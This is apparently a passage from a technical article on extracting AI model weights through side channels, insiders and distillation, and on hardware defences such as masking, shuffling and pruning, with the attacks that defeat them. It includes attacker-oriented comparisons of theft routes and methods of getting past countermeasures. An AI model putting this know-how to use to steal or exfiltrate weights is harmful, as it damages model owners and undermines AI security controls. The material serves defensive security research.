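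A distilled model may lack some of the original's abilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up over time.

An insider can get an exact copy instead. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and past leaks support this. RAND refers to one or arguably two cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both models got out through people who had been given access. Axios also mentions a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, these included details of Google's TPU systems. Such files could help with CPA, which requires knowledge of the hardware.

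| Route | Camera with a compact model | Large model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory | Cheapest if the weights are unencrypted | Requires access to a guarded system |
| Recovering the decryption key | Promising if the cipher is unprotected | Requires access close to the hardware |
| Bribing or recruiting an insider | Possible, but anyone can buy the product | Exact copy, with a high risk of prosecution |
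| Querying and training a substitute | Cheap if the output is visible | Cheapest, but the copy is approximate |
| Power analysis of the weights | Conceivable for small networks | Impractical on current evidence |

On current evidence, copying the memory is therefore the cheapest attack on a camera with unencrypted weights. If the maker has encrypted them, querying is probably cheapest where the output is visible, and key recovery is worth trying where it isn't. Power analysis of the array is mainly useful when all three fail. For the large model, distillation is the cheapest option for an attacker who wants similar abilities. An attacker who needs the exact weights would do better to recruit an insider or break into the company's computers.

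### When is it legal to extract the weights?

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypted weights could qualify even in a product that anyone can buy, because a buyer can't easily learn their values.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a trade secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery and electronic espionage but expressly exclude reverse engineering. Someone who buys a camera, measures its power consumption and calculates the weights has therefore probably not broken this law, though stealing the camera first or secretly recording signals from a competitor's data centre probably would break it.

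The European Union's Directive 2016/943 takes a similar approach. Article 3 allows people to discover a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available, or of one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. A company testing a prototype under a confidentiality agreement, for example, would have such a duty.

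A manufacturer can prohibit reverse engineering by contract. US courts have enforced such terms, including in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), where a federal appeals court upheld a ban in a software licence. A buyer who violates a similar licence might have to pay damages for breach of contract. It is less clear that the violation would also count as trade secret theft, because a promise not to examine a product differs from a promise to keep information secret.

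European law leaves a similar uncertainty. The directive's introduction describes reverse engineering as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but adds that other laws can limit such agreements. Article 3 also seems to apply the condition about existing duties only to products in someone's possession, not to those on public sale. A camera maker that relied on its terms of sale could therefore face a dispute about whether those terms make the extraction unlawful or only a breach of contract.

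Contracts also bind only those who agree to them, and a second-hand buyer may never have accepted the manufacturer's terms. Renting out the cameras would give the manufacturer more control because, as the owner, it could require each customer to return the device unopened. But if one person lawfully extracted the weights and published them, the weights would no longer be secret.

### What security guidance covers

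RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for AI companies, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including side-channel attacks. RAND notes that many people consider extracting a full model through side channels infeasible, because models are large and side channels reveal information slowly. But it warns that AI accelerators are relatively new and may leak weights through their power consumption. Side channels were among the subjects its experts disagreed about most.

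Protection specifically against leaking signals begins at level 4. Companies at this level shield stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and ban unauthorised devices near the hardware. TEMPEST is a US government term for spying on unintended emissions from electronic equipment. Level 5 adds measures such as injecting noise and varying the timing of operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5.

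Several organisations have since built on this work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a group with more than 50 participants is developing a technical roadmap and standard for level 5. The agenda for a data centre security workshop, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026), listed talks on this project and on a RAND standard for level 3. In July 2026, NIST released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original framework from weights to research methods and design knowledge.

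*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks among the critical but neglected areas that governments should fund.

These documents mainly concern data centres, where power analysis is hardest to carry out. A camera maker might learn more from smart-card certification, which assumes that attackers can buy the product and take it apart.

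RAND's level 4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor and lets customers check that the hardware and software are genuine. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported it as a next step. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's data-centre GPUs encrypt everything they send to the main processor, so a device that taps the connection records only encrypted data.

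Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the product addresses "basic physical attacks", such as tapping a connection, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't mention power analysis, but an attack that requires a probe on the chip and thousands of recordings almost certainly belongs in the second group. Their section on side channels covers remote-management and debugging connections, as well as performance counters, which record the chip's activity and could reveal information about its work. Nvidia restricts or disables these in confidential mode, but the arithmetic units still have to process the decrypted weights.

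## Masking the computation

Masking is a defence that mixes fresh random numbers into a calculation, so that an attacker who knows the input still can't predict what the registers contain. An arithmetic unit has to multiply by the real weight, but its input can be masked. Designers of cipher chips have used masking for more than twenty years.

### Splitting an input into shares

Suppose a PE holds the weight 22 and the next input is 5. Without protection, it computes 110, and the attacker can test this product against the products for the other 255 candidate weights. A masked chip first draws a random number, say 37, and splits the input into two shares, 37 and 5 − 37 = −32. The PE multiplies each share separately, which gives 814 and −704, and the two results add up to 110.

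The next time the input is 5, the random number might be 12, making the shares 12 and −7 and the products 264 and −154. An attacker who guesses the weight correctly still doesn't know whether to predict 814, 264 or something else, so ordinary CPA fails. An attacker who learned the random numbers could proceed as before, so the chip has to keep them secret and use each only once.

The method works for a whole dot product, because the chip can add up each set of shares separately. Take the neuron with the weights 3, 4 and 2 and the inputs 5, 1 and 6. If the random numbers are 37, 10 and 20, the running totals are:

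| Values sent through the PEs | After weight 3 | After weight 4 | After weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers 37, 10, 20 | 111 | 151 | 191 |
| Masked inputs −32, −9, −14 | −96 | −132 | −160 |

The final totals, 191 and −160, add up to 31, the same result as without masking.

### Why activation functions are difficult

The chip applies the activation function after the dot product. If the function replaces negative values with zero, applying it to each share separately turns 814 and −704 into 814 and 0, which add up to 814 instead of the correct 110. The chip could add the shares first, but then the real total would appear in a register, where an attacker could target it.

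The chip therefore has to find the sign of the sum without calculating the sum. It can do this one bit at a time with logic operations, but these need a different kind of share. In Boolean masking, the chip combines a secret bit with a random bit by exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Converting between the two kinds takes extra circuits and random bits. A neural network switches between arithmetic and logic in every layer. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent note in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* that each is efficient to mask on its own, but that masking is much less efficient when a calculation interleaves them.

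Glitches are also a problem because a logic gate whose inputs arrive at slightly different times can briefly output a wrong value that depends on both shares. Designers add registers between the steps to stop glitches from spreading.

### MaskedNet and the sign bit

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented the first neural network hardware with a defence against power analysis. Its binarised network recognises handwritten digits using only the weights +1 and −1. The hardware adds or subtracts 784 pixels in an adder tree, which adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on for ten levels.

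The group first attacked an unprotected version on an FPGA. A register at the second level of the tree holds the sum of four pixels, each with a plus or minus sign, so the attacker has to test only 16 combinations of signs. The right one stood out after about 45,000 traces, as did the combination with all four signs reversed, which the group had expected. The group also reports a figure of 200 traces for its design without masking, but that figure probably refers to an attack on the activation function.

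Masking the adder tree was harder than masking a cipher. Most ciphers use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, but neural networks use ordinary signed integers. If a pixel has the value 200 and the chip subtracts a random number between 0 and 255, the result is positive for 200 of the 256 possible numbers, or 78% of the time. For a pixel of 5, it is positive only 2% of the time. The sign of the masked value still depends on the pixel. A weight of −1 reverses that sign, so an attacker who sends bright pixels could infer the weight from how often the sign bit is set.

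Dubey and colleagues dealt with this by building the sign-bit circuits from pairs of gates that produce opposite outputs. The chip resets both gates to zero before every step, so exactly one of them then switches, whatever the sign is, and the power consumption should stay the same. But the pairs were not perfectly balanced, and after 40,000 traces the group could still tell positive from negative values. It had sorted the traces by the true sign, which a real attacker wouldn't know, so an actual attack would probably need more traces.

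The masked version takes 7,248 clock cycles per picture instead of 3,192, or 2.3 times as many, because the two sets of shares go through the adder tree one after the other. It also needs 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the small units from which an FPGA builds its logic. The paper's abstract gives almost the same two factors but seems to have swapped them.

The group tested the defence by running the same attacks with the random number generator off and then on. The attacks worked with it off, which confirmed that the measurements were good enough, but failed with it on, even with 100,000 traces.

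### Attacks that combine the shares

Together, the shares still determine the secret. Suppose a chip splits a secret bit into two Boolean shares and draws one unit of power for each share that is 1:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Power | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | always 1 | 1 |

The average power is the same whether the secret is 0 or 1, so ordinary CPA doesn't reveal it. However, the power varies when the secret is 0 and stays constant when it is 1. An attacker can therefore subtract the average from each measurement and square the result, which gives 1 for a secret of 0 and 0 for a secret of 1. Cryptographers call this a second-order attack, and they call a defence that stops only attacks on single shares first-order secure.

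Dubey and colleagues mounted a successful second-order attack on the activation function of their own masked design, using about 3,700 traces. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* overlooks this result when it states that no second-order attack on a neural network was known as of January 2026.

MaskedNet was tested on a low-noise board. A second-order attack would need many more traces on a noisier chip, because squaring the measurements also squares the noise. Where noise dominates, ordinary CPA needs about four times as many traces when the noise doubles, and a second-order attack needs about 16 times as many. With ten times the noise, the 200 traces for the unmasked design would become 20,000, and the 3,700 for the masked design would become 37 million. By these rough estimates, masking works best on a chip that is already noisy.

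A designer can also use more shares. Protecting against attacks that combine d shares usually takes at least d + 1 shares, and each additional share requires more circuits and random numbers.

Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) go further in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*. They call masking ineffective against attacks that use machine learning, since these can also exploit differences in variance. The table above shows that this is possible in principle, but Yan and colleagues did not test it on a masked accelerator. They focused mainly on attacks that recover a network's architecture, which masking does little to prevent because a masked layer still has a recognisable length and sequence of operations.

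### Changing the network to suit the mask

A more thorough repair for the sign bit is to use Boolean shares everywhere, including in the adders. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) describes such a design. The design withstood first-order attacks with millions of traces, but its area-delay product was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of an unprotected version. The group combined it with shuffling to make second-order attacks harder.

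*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network instead. The network calculates all its sums modulo 32,768, so a total that reaches 32,768 wraps around to zero. If the input is 5 and the random number is 37, the second share is 32,736 instead of −32, because 37 + 32,736 = 32,773, which wraps around to 5. Every value of the second share is equally likely, whatever the input, and there is no separate sign bit to leak.

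Negative totals end up in the upper half of the range, so the activation function only has to check which half a total is in. The range must be large enough that totals don't wrap around into the wrong half. With a modulus of 8,192, large totals did wrap around, and the network misclassified about 36% of handwritten digits as a result. With a modulus of 32,768, it misclassified 1.23%, compared with about 1% for an ordinary binarised network.

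The change greatly reduces the hardware and random bits needed to protect addition. The group estimates that a 15-bit adder with Boolean masking takes 716 lookup tables and 45 random bits per cycle. With arithmetic shares, the chip needs only 15 random bits and a second ordinary adder, which takes at most ten lookup tables. The complete design still uses about three times as many lookup tables and 4.5 times as many flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) as an unprotected one, mostly for activation functions and conversions. Its running time hardly changes, because the second adder works in parallel with the first.

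The group used the same kind of fixed-versus-random comparison that Kurian and colleagues later applied to the Edge TPU. It found no first-order leak in two million traces, or in ten million traces of a short part of the computation. These tests used a smaller network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 1,024. One inference of the full network took 1.9 seconds at the slow clock speed chosen for the measurements, so two million inferences would have taken 44 days.

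The tests did not cover profiled attacks, which matter because ModuloNET masks the inputs but not the weights. The chip handles the same weight at the same moment in every inference. CPA can't use this because it needs power that varies with the known inputs, but an attacker with an identical device could learn what each weight looks like in the trace. Dubey and Aysu acknowledge in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* that template attacks remain an issue for this reason. Their security proof also assumes that the attacker cannot measure the circuit that creates the shares.

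### A chip that masks the weights too

A group at MIT built a masked accelerator as a custom chip instead of on an FPGA. It handles multi-bit weights and protects both weights and inputs. The weights arrive encrypted, and a masked circuit on the chip decrypts them.

The chip splits every bit into three Boolean shares, using a method called threshold implementation. An unprotected AND gate combines two bits. With three shares for each, there are nine pairs to combine, and the chip distributes them over three outputs:

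- The first output uses only shares 2 and 3 of each bit.
- The second uses only shares 1 and 3.
- The third uses only shares 1 and 2.

None of the three circuits receives all the shares of a bit, so even a glitch cannot reveal it. This requires nine small AND operations instead of one, plus random bits. The third share protects against glitches but does not by itself make the chip secure against second-order attacks.

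*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) gives the energy for one protected MAC as 11.5 picojoules, compared with 2.1 without protection. In a camera that does 100 million MACs per picture and takes 30 pictures a second, protection would raise the power for the MACs from about 6 to 35 milliwatts. This increase would matter little in a large device but would shorten the battery life of a small sensor. The group's journal paper, *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, confirms the 5.5-fold increase in energy and reports 64% more area.

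In the fixed-versus-random test, the unprotected MAC showed a leak after about 1,200 traces, while the masked one showed none after two million. Recovering a weight from the unprotected MAC could take more traces than detecting the leak.

Maji told Electronics For You that the group had reduced the overhead by skipping some steps, and that doing so can make the network less accurate.

In 2023, the Munich group that studied parallelism also built a masked accelerator. It uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. The group found no leak in two million measurements, and the accelerator ran up to 38 times faster than masked software. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that masking slows software by a factor of about two to five.

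| Design | Weights | Extra hardware | Extra time or energy | First-order tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, FPGA | binary | 2.7 times the lookup tables | 2.3 times the cycles | attack failed with 100,000 traces |
| ModuloNET, FPGA | binary | 3 times the lookup tables | almost no extra time | no leak in 2 million traces |
| MIT chip | several bits | 1.64 times the area | 5.5 times the energy, 1.4 times the delay | no leak in 2 million traces |

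The hardware figures are not directly comparable because the MIT figure covers the whole chip, including its memory. This makes the increase look smaller than it would if only the logic were counted.

None of these designs uses floating-point numbers, which are difficult to split into shares. Suppose a chip masks the 16-bit floating-point input 0.25 with the random number 2,048. The second share should be −2,047.75, but the chip rounds it to −2,048 because the format can't store the exact value. The shares then add up to zero, and the input is lost. The floating-point arrays in Google's Cloud TPUs would therefore need a different number format to be masked this way.

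### What a masked systolic array would need

The grid of a systolic array only multiplies and adds, so the chip could mask it without any logic operations inside the PEs. In a weight-stationary array, the chip could run the random numbers and the masked inputs through separately, using the same loaded weights, but this would halve the array's speed. Adding a second array would keep the speed but double the area. In either case, the activation-function circuits at the edge of the array would also need masking.

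The two shares of an input should not follow each other directly, because each result register would go from one share of a total to the other, and the number of flipped bits would depend on both. When the real total is zero, for example, the second share is the negative of the first, so almost all the bits flip, while fewer flip for a large total. The chip could avoid this by processing a whole batch of random numbers before the batch of masked inputs, but it would have to store the first set of results in the meantime.

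The shares also have to wrap around at the same point as the final total, which makes them wider than 8 bits. If they wrapped around at 256, 5 could be split into 37 and 224. Multiplying these by the weight 22 gives 814 and 4,928, which add up to 5,742 instead of 110. The result is too large by 256 × 22 = 5,632 because the two shares add up to 256 more than 5. With 32-bit totals, each PE would have to multiply a 32-bit share by an 8-bit weight, which takes a multiplier more than three times as large as one for two 8-bit numbers. ModuloNET avoids the larger multiplier because its weights are only +1 or −1.

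An array with 256 rows would also need 256 random 32-bit numbers, or 8,192 random bits, for every input vector. ModuloNET, by comparison, uses 96 random bits per cycle.

Even then, the weights would be exposed to an attacker with an identical device. A weight of zero gives a product of zero whatever the random number is, and an even weight such as 22 gives only even products. To hide this, the chip would have to split the weight too, for example into 50 and −28. One multiplication then becomes four:

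| | Weight share 50 | Weight share −28 |
|---|---|---|
| Input share 37 | 1,850 | −1,036 |
| Input share −32 | −1,600 | 896 |

The four products add up to 110. The chip has to mix in another random number before it adds up the first row, because 1,850 − 1,036 is 814, or 37 × 22, which depends on the real weight, 22. Protecting both inputs and weights would therefore take four wide multiplications per MAC and more random bits.

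As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of a masked systolic array. The simulated array in *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* has no masking. A designer could add shares to such a model, but it only approximates the hardware's timing, so it would probably miss leaks caused by glitches.

### Do highly parallel arrays need masking?

Because of this overhead, a designer would prefer to avoid masking. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* recommends masking or shuffling for accelerators with fewer than 15 PEs, but relies on parallelism to protect larger ones if the PEs share their inputs and the attacker can measure only total power.

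Zhu and colleagues propose parallel channels instead of masking, and these protected some networks better than others. For VGG-16 and MobileNet, the attack's success rate fell below 4.5%, and the correct weight ranked on average between 100th and 130th of 256 candidates, which is close to random. For the small network LeNet-5, with six channels in parallel, the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

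The argument also depends on the PEs sharing an input. The adder tree in MaskedNet processes 784 pixels at once, far more than 15, but about 45,000 traces of the chip's total power were enough to attack the unprotected version. Each part of the tree works on different pixels, so with random inputs the noise from the other parts averages out. The noise from most PEs in a large weight-stationary array would average out in the same way. A designer would therefore have to measure such an array rather than assume that its thousands of PEs make it safe.

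Parallelism still helps protect a masked array, because noise from the other PEs means a second-order attack needs many more traces. A small electromagnetic probe held over a few PEs removes part of this benefit. The Munich researchers suggest masking as protection against such probes, and it would stop ordinary CPA. But the less noise the probe picks up from the rest of the chip, the closer the attacker gets to the low-noise conditions in which 3,700 traces were enough to defeat two-share masking.

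## Shuffling, random register values, hiding and pruning

Masking can double or triple the hardware or the running time, so designers have looked for defences with less overhead. Most of these leave the secret-dependent values in the chip but make them harder to find in the traces.

### Shuffling the order of operations

The chip can add a neuron's products in a new random order for every inference, because the order doesn't change the sum. For example, a neuron with the weights 3, 4 and 2 and the inputs 5, 1 and 6 normally goes through the running totals 15, 19 and 31. If the chip adds the last product first, the totals are 12, 27 and 31. The chip can also compute the neurons of a layer in any order. The attacker then doesn't know which weight the chip is using at a given moment.

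In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022), Brosch, Probst and Sigl added shuffling to a network on a microcontroller. They concluded from theory and measurements that an attack on a commonly used network would no longer be feasible in a reasonable time. In *MACPruning* (2025), Ding, Gongye and colleagues reported that shuffling increases running time by 18%.

If an operation can happen at any of 16 moments, only one trace in 16 contains it at a given moment, so the correlation ρ falls to a sixteenth. The number of traces needed grows with 1/ρ², so the attacker needs 16², or 256, times as many. This rule comes from the textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp.

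*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) applies shuffling to a masked design that computes its neurons one after another. The chip keeps the usual order but starts at a random neuron. This gives each neuron 1,024 possible positions, which would multiply the number of traces an attack needs by about a million, the square of 1,024. An attack that took 1,000 traces would then take a billion, or 17 months at the pace of the BarraCUDA experiment. The random start added only 16 lookup tables to a design with 8,724. Because the order stays the same, an attacker who locates one neuron in a trace also knows the positions of all the others.

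*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) claims that the number of traces needed grows with the number of possible orders, so that recovering one neuron with 64 weights would take about 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces a second. This greatly overstates the protection, because the attacker only needs to know how often the targeted operation happens at a given moment, not the whole order. The attack on their unprotected network took 100 traces. By the square rule, shuffling across 64 positions raises this to about 410,000, which would take seven minutes to record at the same speed.

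An attacker can get by with fewer traces still by adding up the samples from all 64 moments. The sum always contains the targeted product and 64 times the noise variance, so the number of traces grows only 64-fold, to 6,400. But shuffling also makes the partial sum depend on the random order, so the attacker has to target single products, where a weight and its double look alike. According to Ding and colleagues, this aliasing affects 191 of the 256 possible weights.

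Shuffling neurons may protect weights better than the square rule suggests. The rule assumes that the other operations are unrelated to the target, but all neurons in a layer receive the same inputs. As in the broadcast design, their power consumption can make a wrong guess correlate better than the right one. With that example's assumed correlations (0.2 between any two neurons and 0.25 for the wrong guess), shuffling 64 neurons lowers the right guess's correlation to (1 + 63 × 0.2) / 64, or 0.21, which is below the wrong guess's 0.25.

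### Attacks on the random order

The random order has to stay secret, but generating it in software can leak it. Programs usually shuffle a list with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. To get a random number in the right range, the program divides a larger random number by the size of the range and keeps the remainder. The power consumption of this division can reveal the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues demonstrated an attack that uses this leak to recover the order. The attacker can then put the operations back in sequence and run CPA as usual.

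They moved the shuffling into a small hardware unit that doesn't have this leak. It adds 2.46% to the area of a microcontroller chip, 3.28% to its power consumption and 0.56% to its running time. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) describes a modified algorithm that protects the division in software, also with little overhead.

Another possible attack analyzes the frequencies in each trace, since moving an operation in time changes its frequency content much less than its position. Dubey and colleagues found no leak in the frequencies of two million traces, but masking was on during the test, so the result doesn't show that shuffling alone would have been enough to prevent a leak.

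### What is left to shuffle in a parallel array

A chip can only shuffle operations that it does at different times. A layer with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons needs about 800,000 multiplications. A chip with a single multiplier does them one at a time, so it can do them in many different orders. A 256 by 256 array divides the layer into 4 × 4 = 16 tiles, and within each tile the wiring determines when each PE receives its input and partial sum.

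The array could process the 16 tiles in random order, and an attacker would then need at most 256 times as many traces. But 784 inputs fill three blocks of 256 rows and leave only 16 inputs for the fourth. The four tiles for this last block would draw much less power than the others, so an attacker could probably recognise them in a single trace.

The chip could also load a neuron's weights into different rows each time and send the inputs to the matching rows. This would change the partial sums, but the chip would have to reload the weights for every new order. A weight-stationary array is efficient because it avoids such reloading. In the design from *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, all PEs work on different neurons at once, so only the order of the inputs and the order of successive groups of neurons can be shuffled.

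Yoshida and colleagues used small arrays in which each neuron has three weights. Shuffling across three positions would multiply the number of traces needed by nine, from 50,000 to 450,000 for the TPU-style array. The group notes that an attacker with enough traces can still succeed against shuffling.

### Filling the result register with random values

Yoshida and colleagues suggested loading a random number into each PE's result register through a separate path to make the register transitions unpredictable. They did not build this defence, but expected it to be easy in a TPU-style array, where the PE overwrites its register with a sum that comes from elsewhere, and harder in a wavefront array, where the PE adds to whatever the register contains.

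Suppose the random number is 100. In the weight-stationary array, a PE with the weight 3 and the inputs 5, 2 and 4 overwrites it immediately. A wavefront PE with the pairs (5, 3), (1, 4) and (6, 2) carries it along:

| Step | Weight-stationary register | Wavefront register |
|---|---|---|
| Random fill | 100 | 100 |
| First write | 15 | 115 |
| Second write | 6 | 119 |
| Third write | 12 | 131 |

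The wavefront array has to remember the 100 and subtract it at the end to get the right answer, 31.

The table also shows that a single fill does little to protect the weight-stationary array. The attacker can't predict how many bits flip between 100 and 15, but the next transition, from 15 to 6, is the same as without the defence. Li and colleagues based their attack on such transitions, so they could have ignored the first write. To be protected, the array needs a new random number before every write, which halves its speed if each fill takes an extra clock cycle.

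Repeated fills stop ordinary CPA on the register, because the number of bits that flip between a uniformly random value and a result has the same distribution for every result. A second-order attack remains possible. If the register goes from 15 to a random number and then to 6, each bit that differs between 15 and 6 flips exactly once over the two steps, while each bit that matches flips either twice or not at all. The average number of flips over both steps is the same for any two results, but the variance depends on how many bits differ, as it does with two Boolean shares.

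A designer could avoid the extra cycles by starting each neuron's sum with a fresh random number instead of zero and subtracting that number when the sum leaves the array. The first PE's register would then go from r + 15 to s + 6, where r and s are unrelated random numbers. This masks only the partial sums. The multipliers would still compute 15 and 6 unprotected, as they do with the random fill.

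In a wavefront array, one fresh random number per dot product partly protects every transition. Adding 15 to a random number flips 3.75 bits on average, while adding 4 flips two, so the power still depends on the product. But adding 30 or −15 also flips 3.75 bits on average, so an attacker who used only these averages could not tell the weight 3 from 6 or −3. The partial sums would no longer help, because their starting value is unknown. A copied network with random sign errors would be useless, so the defence helps more here than in the TPU-style array, although it is harder to build.

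### Constant power and added noise

Hiding is meant to make power consumption independent of the data. One method is complementary logic, the paired gates that MaskedNet used for its sign bits. With such gates, a register changing from 15 to 19 should draw as much current as one that stays at 15.

Yoshida and colleagues note that this takes a larger circuit than the original. Every gate has to be paired with a second one, so the logic at least doubles in size. Resetting the pairs before each step takes part of a clock cycle or a whole extra cycle. Power consumption rises because one gate in each pair switches at every step, even when the input is zero and an ordinary multiplier would be almost idle.

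Some leakage remains because the two gates and their wires are never exactly alike. If one draws 5% more current than the other, the signal shrinks to roughly a twentieth. In a noisy measurement, the attacker needs about 400 times as many traces, or 8 million instead of 20,000, which is still fewer than BarraCUDA's 20 million. A small electromagnetic probe can also be closer to one gate than the other, and Dubey and colleagues cite earlier work in which such local measurements defeated well-balanced logic.

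*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) lists two hiding designs made specifically for systolic arrays. One uses complementary logic. The other switches the frequency and phase of the MAC units' clock, which shifts the leak in time but doesn't remove it, so an attacker can try to realign the traces.

A chip can also run extra circuits that draw random amounts of current, but these fluctuations must be about ten times as large as all the existing noise to make an attack take 100 times longer. Li and colleagues' attack on a single column succeeded even though the noise variance was about 250 times the signal variance. Yan and colleagues write that attackers can remove simple noise by repeating a measurement and processing the signals.

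### MACPruning: skipping some of the work

Neural networks can often recognise a picture even when part of it is missing. Ding and colleagues relied on this in MACPruning, a defence for microcontrollers that skips randomly chosen pixels and their multiplications in every inference. They protect only the first layer, because an attacker who can't recover its weights can't calculate the inputs to the second.

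Skipping a pixel moves later operations to earlier moments and changes the partial sums. With the weights 3, 4 and 2 and the inputs 5, 1 and 6, skipping the second pixel gives the partial sums 15 and 27 instead of 15, 19 and 31. An attacker who doesn't know about the skipped pixel predicts the later sums incorrectly and expects them at the wrong time.

If the chip processes each pixel with probability p, Ding and colleagues calculate that recovering the weight in position j takes more traces by a factor of

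R = 1 / (p² · max(p, 1 − p)^(2(j − 1))).

For p = 0.5, this is 4ʲ. The first five operations all happen as usual in only one trace out of 32, so recovering the fifth weight takes 32², or 1,024, times as many traces. An attack that would otherwise take 1,000 traces would need about a million, which the group treats as the limit of what is practical.

The group tested the formula with electromagnetic measurements on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 168 MHz. The signal weakened about as much as predicted. But the trace counts are estimated from the SNR, not measured in a completed attack.

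Skipping half of all pixels at random makes the network less accurate, so the group also trained a map of important pixels that the chip never skips. In one configuration, 40% of the pixels are important and the chip processes each of the others with probability 0.5, so 70% are active on average. MobileNet V2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.15% to about 91.5%, and the running time rose by 0.61%. Important pixels tend to lie near the centre of the picture, while the attack has to start in the upper left corner, where the randomness is greatest.

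Ding and colleagues also considered a stronger attacker who combines all the sequences in which a weight appears at the same moment. They regarded this attack as theoretical because combining so many different predictions is difficult. But by their own formula, the defence is much weaker against it. With p = 0.5, the number of traces needed rises by a factor of roughly 6.3 times the weight's position, which reaches 1,000 only at position 160. The last of the 864 weights in MobileNet V2's first layer would take about 5,400 times as many traces as without the defence, or 5.4 million if the original attack took 1,000. The exponential growth therefore depends on the attacker not knowing, and being unable to work out, which pixels the chip skipped.

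### How Double Strike recovered the weights

Casalino and colleagues showed in January 2026 that an attacker can read the skipped pixels directly from the trace. They wrote their own version from the published description because Ding's group had not released its code. They ran it on another Cortex-M4 at only 7.37 MHz, a low clock speed that makes measurements easier.

For each pixel, the program first checks whether it is important. If not, a random bit determines whether to process or skip it. Each of the three outcomes takes a different path through the program and leaves a pattern of a different length and shape. The attack uses these patterns in four steps:

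1. The attacker identifies the pattern for an important pixel, a less important one that the chip processes, and one that it skips.
2. A program slides the three patterns along each trace and labels every operation with the best match.
3. The attacker sets the skipped pixels to zero in the known inputs. In the example above, the second input becomes 0, and the predicted totals are 15, 15 and 27, which match what the chip computed.
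4. The attacker cuts out the segments for the important pixels and joins them together, so that each weight appears at the same place in every trace. Ordinary CPA then works again.

The test network had five neurons in its first layer. Casalino and colleagues attacked seven weights of each, leaving out the very first because of aliasing. The table shows how many weights they recovered with up to 50,000 traces:

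| Version | Important weights | Less important weights |
|---|---|---|
| Without MACPruning | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| With MACPruning, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| With MACPruning, after preprocessing | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The preprocessing therefore completely defeated the defence in this test, as the one weight the attack missed was also missed without MACPruning. The recovery of the less important weights was surprising, because the attack discards their segments. The group found that the processor also leaked each of these weights during the next operation, which belonged to an important pixel.

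As in the GPU attacks, the experiment assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights when targeting each one, so it does not show that an attacker could recover a complete layer unaided.

### Why the defence failed

The formula for R assumes the random choices are unknown, but the chip leaked them in the traces the attacker was already recording. They were much easier to read than the weights, because skipping a multiplication changes the length of a trace by whole clock cycles. Software shuffling has the same weakness when the division it uses leaks the order.

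Removing the branches from the program would not be enough. Casalino and colleagues outline an attack on a version that processes important and less important pixels with the same code. Skipping a pixel still looks different from processing it, so the attacker can mark a pixel as important if the chip never skips it. A less important pixel has a one in two chance of being processed in each inference, so the chance that it is never skipped in 20 inferences is about one in a million. The group did not test this attack.

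The chip could perform a dummy multiplication whenever it skips a pixel, and discard the result. If the dummy looked the same as a real multiplication in the power trace, the attacker could no longer tell which pixels the chip skipped. But the chip would do as much work as in an ordinary inference and still lose accuracy.

On a systolic array, skipping a pixel would mean setting its input to zero. This would not shift later operations, because the array's timing does not depend on its inputs, so only the unpredictable partial sums would protect the weights. A zero also idles a multiplier in every column it passes through, and with 256 columns the drop in power might be large enough to reveal which inputs the chip had removed. Ding and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to parallel hardware, but they tested it only on the microcontroller.

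### Adversarial noise

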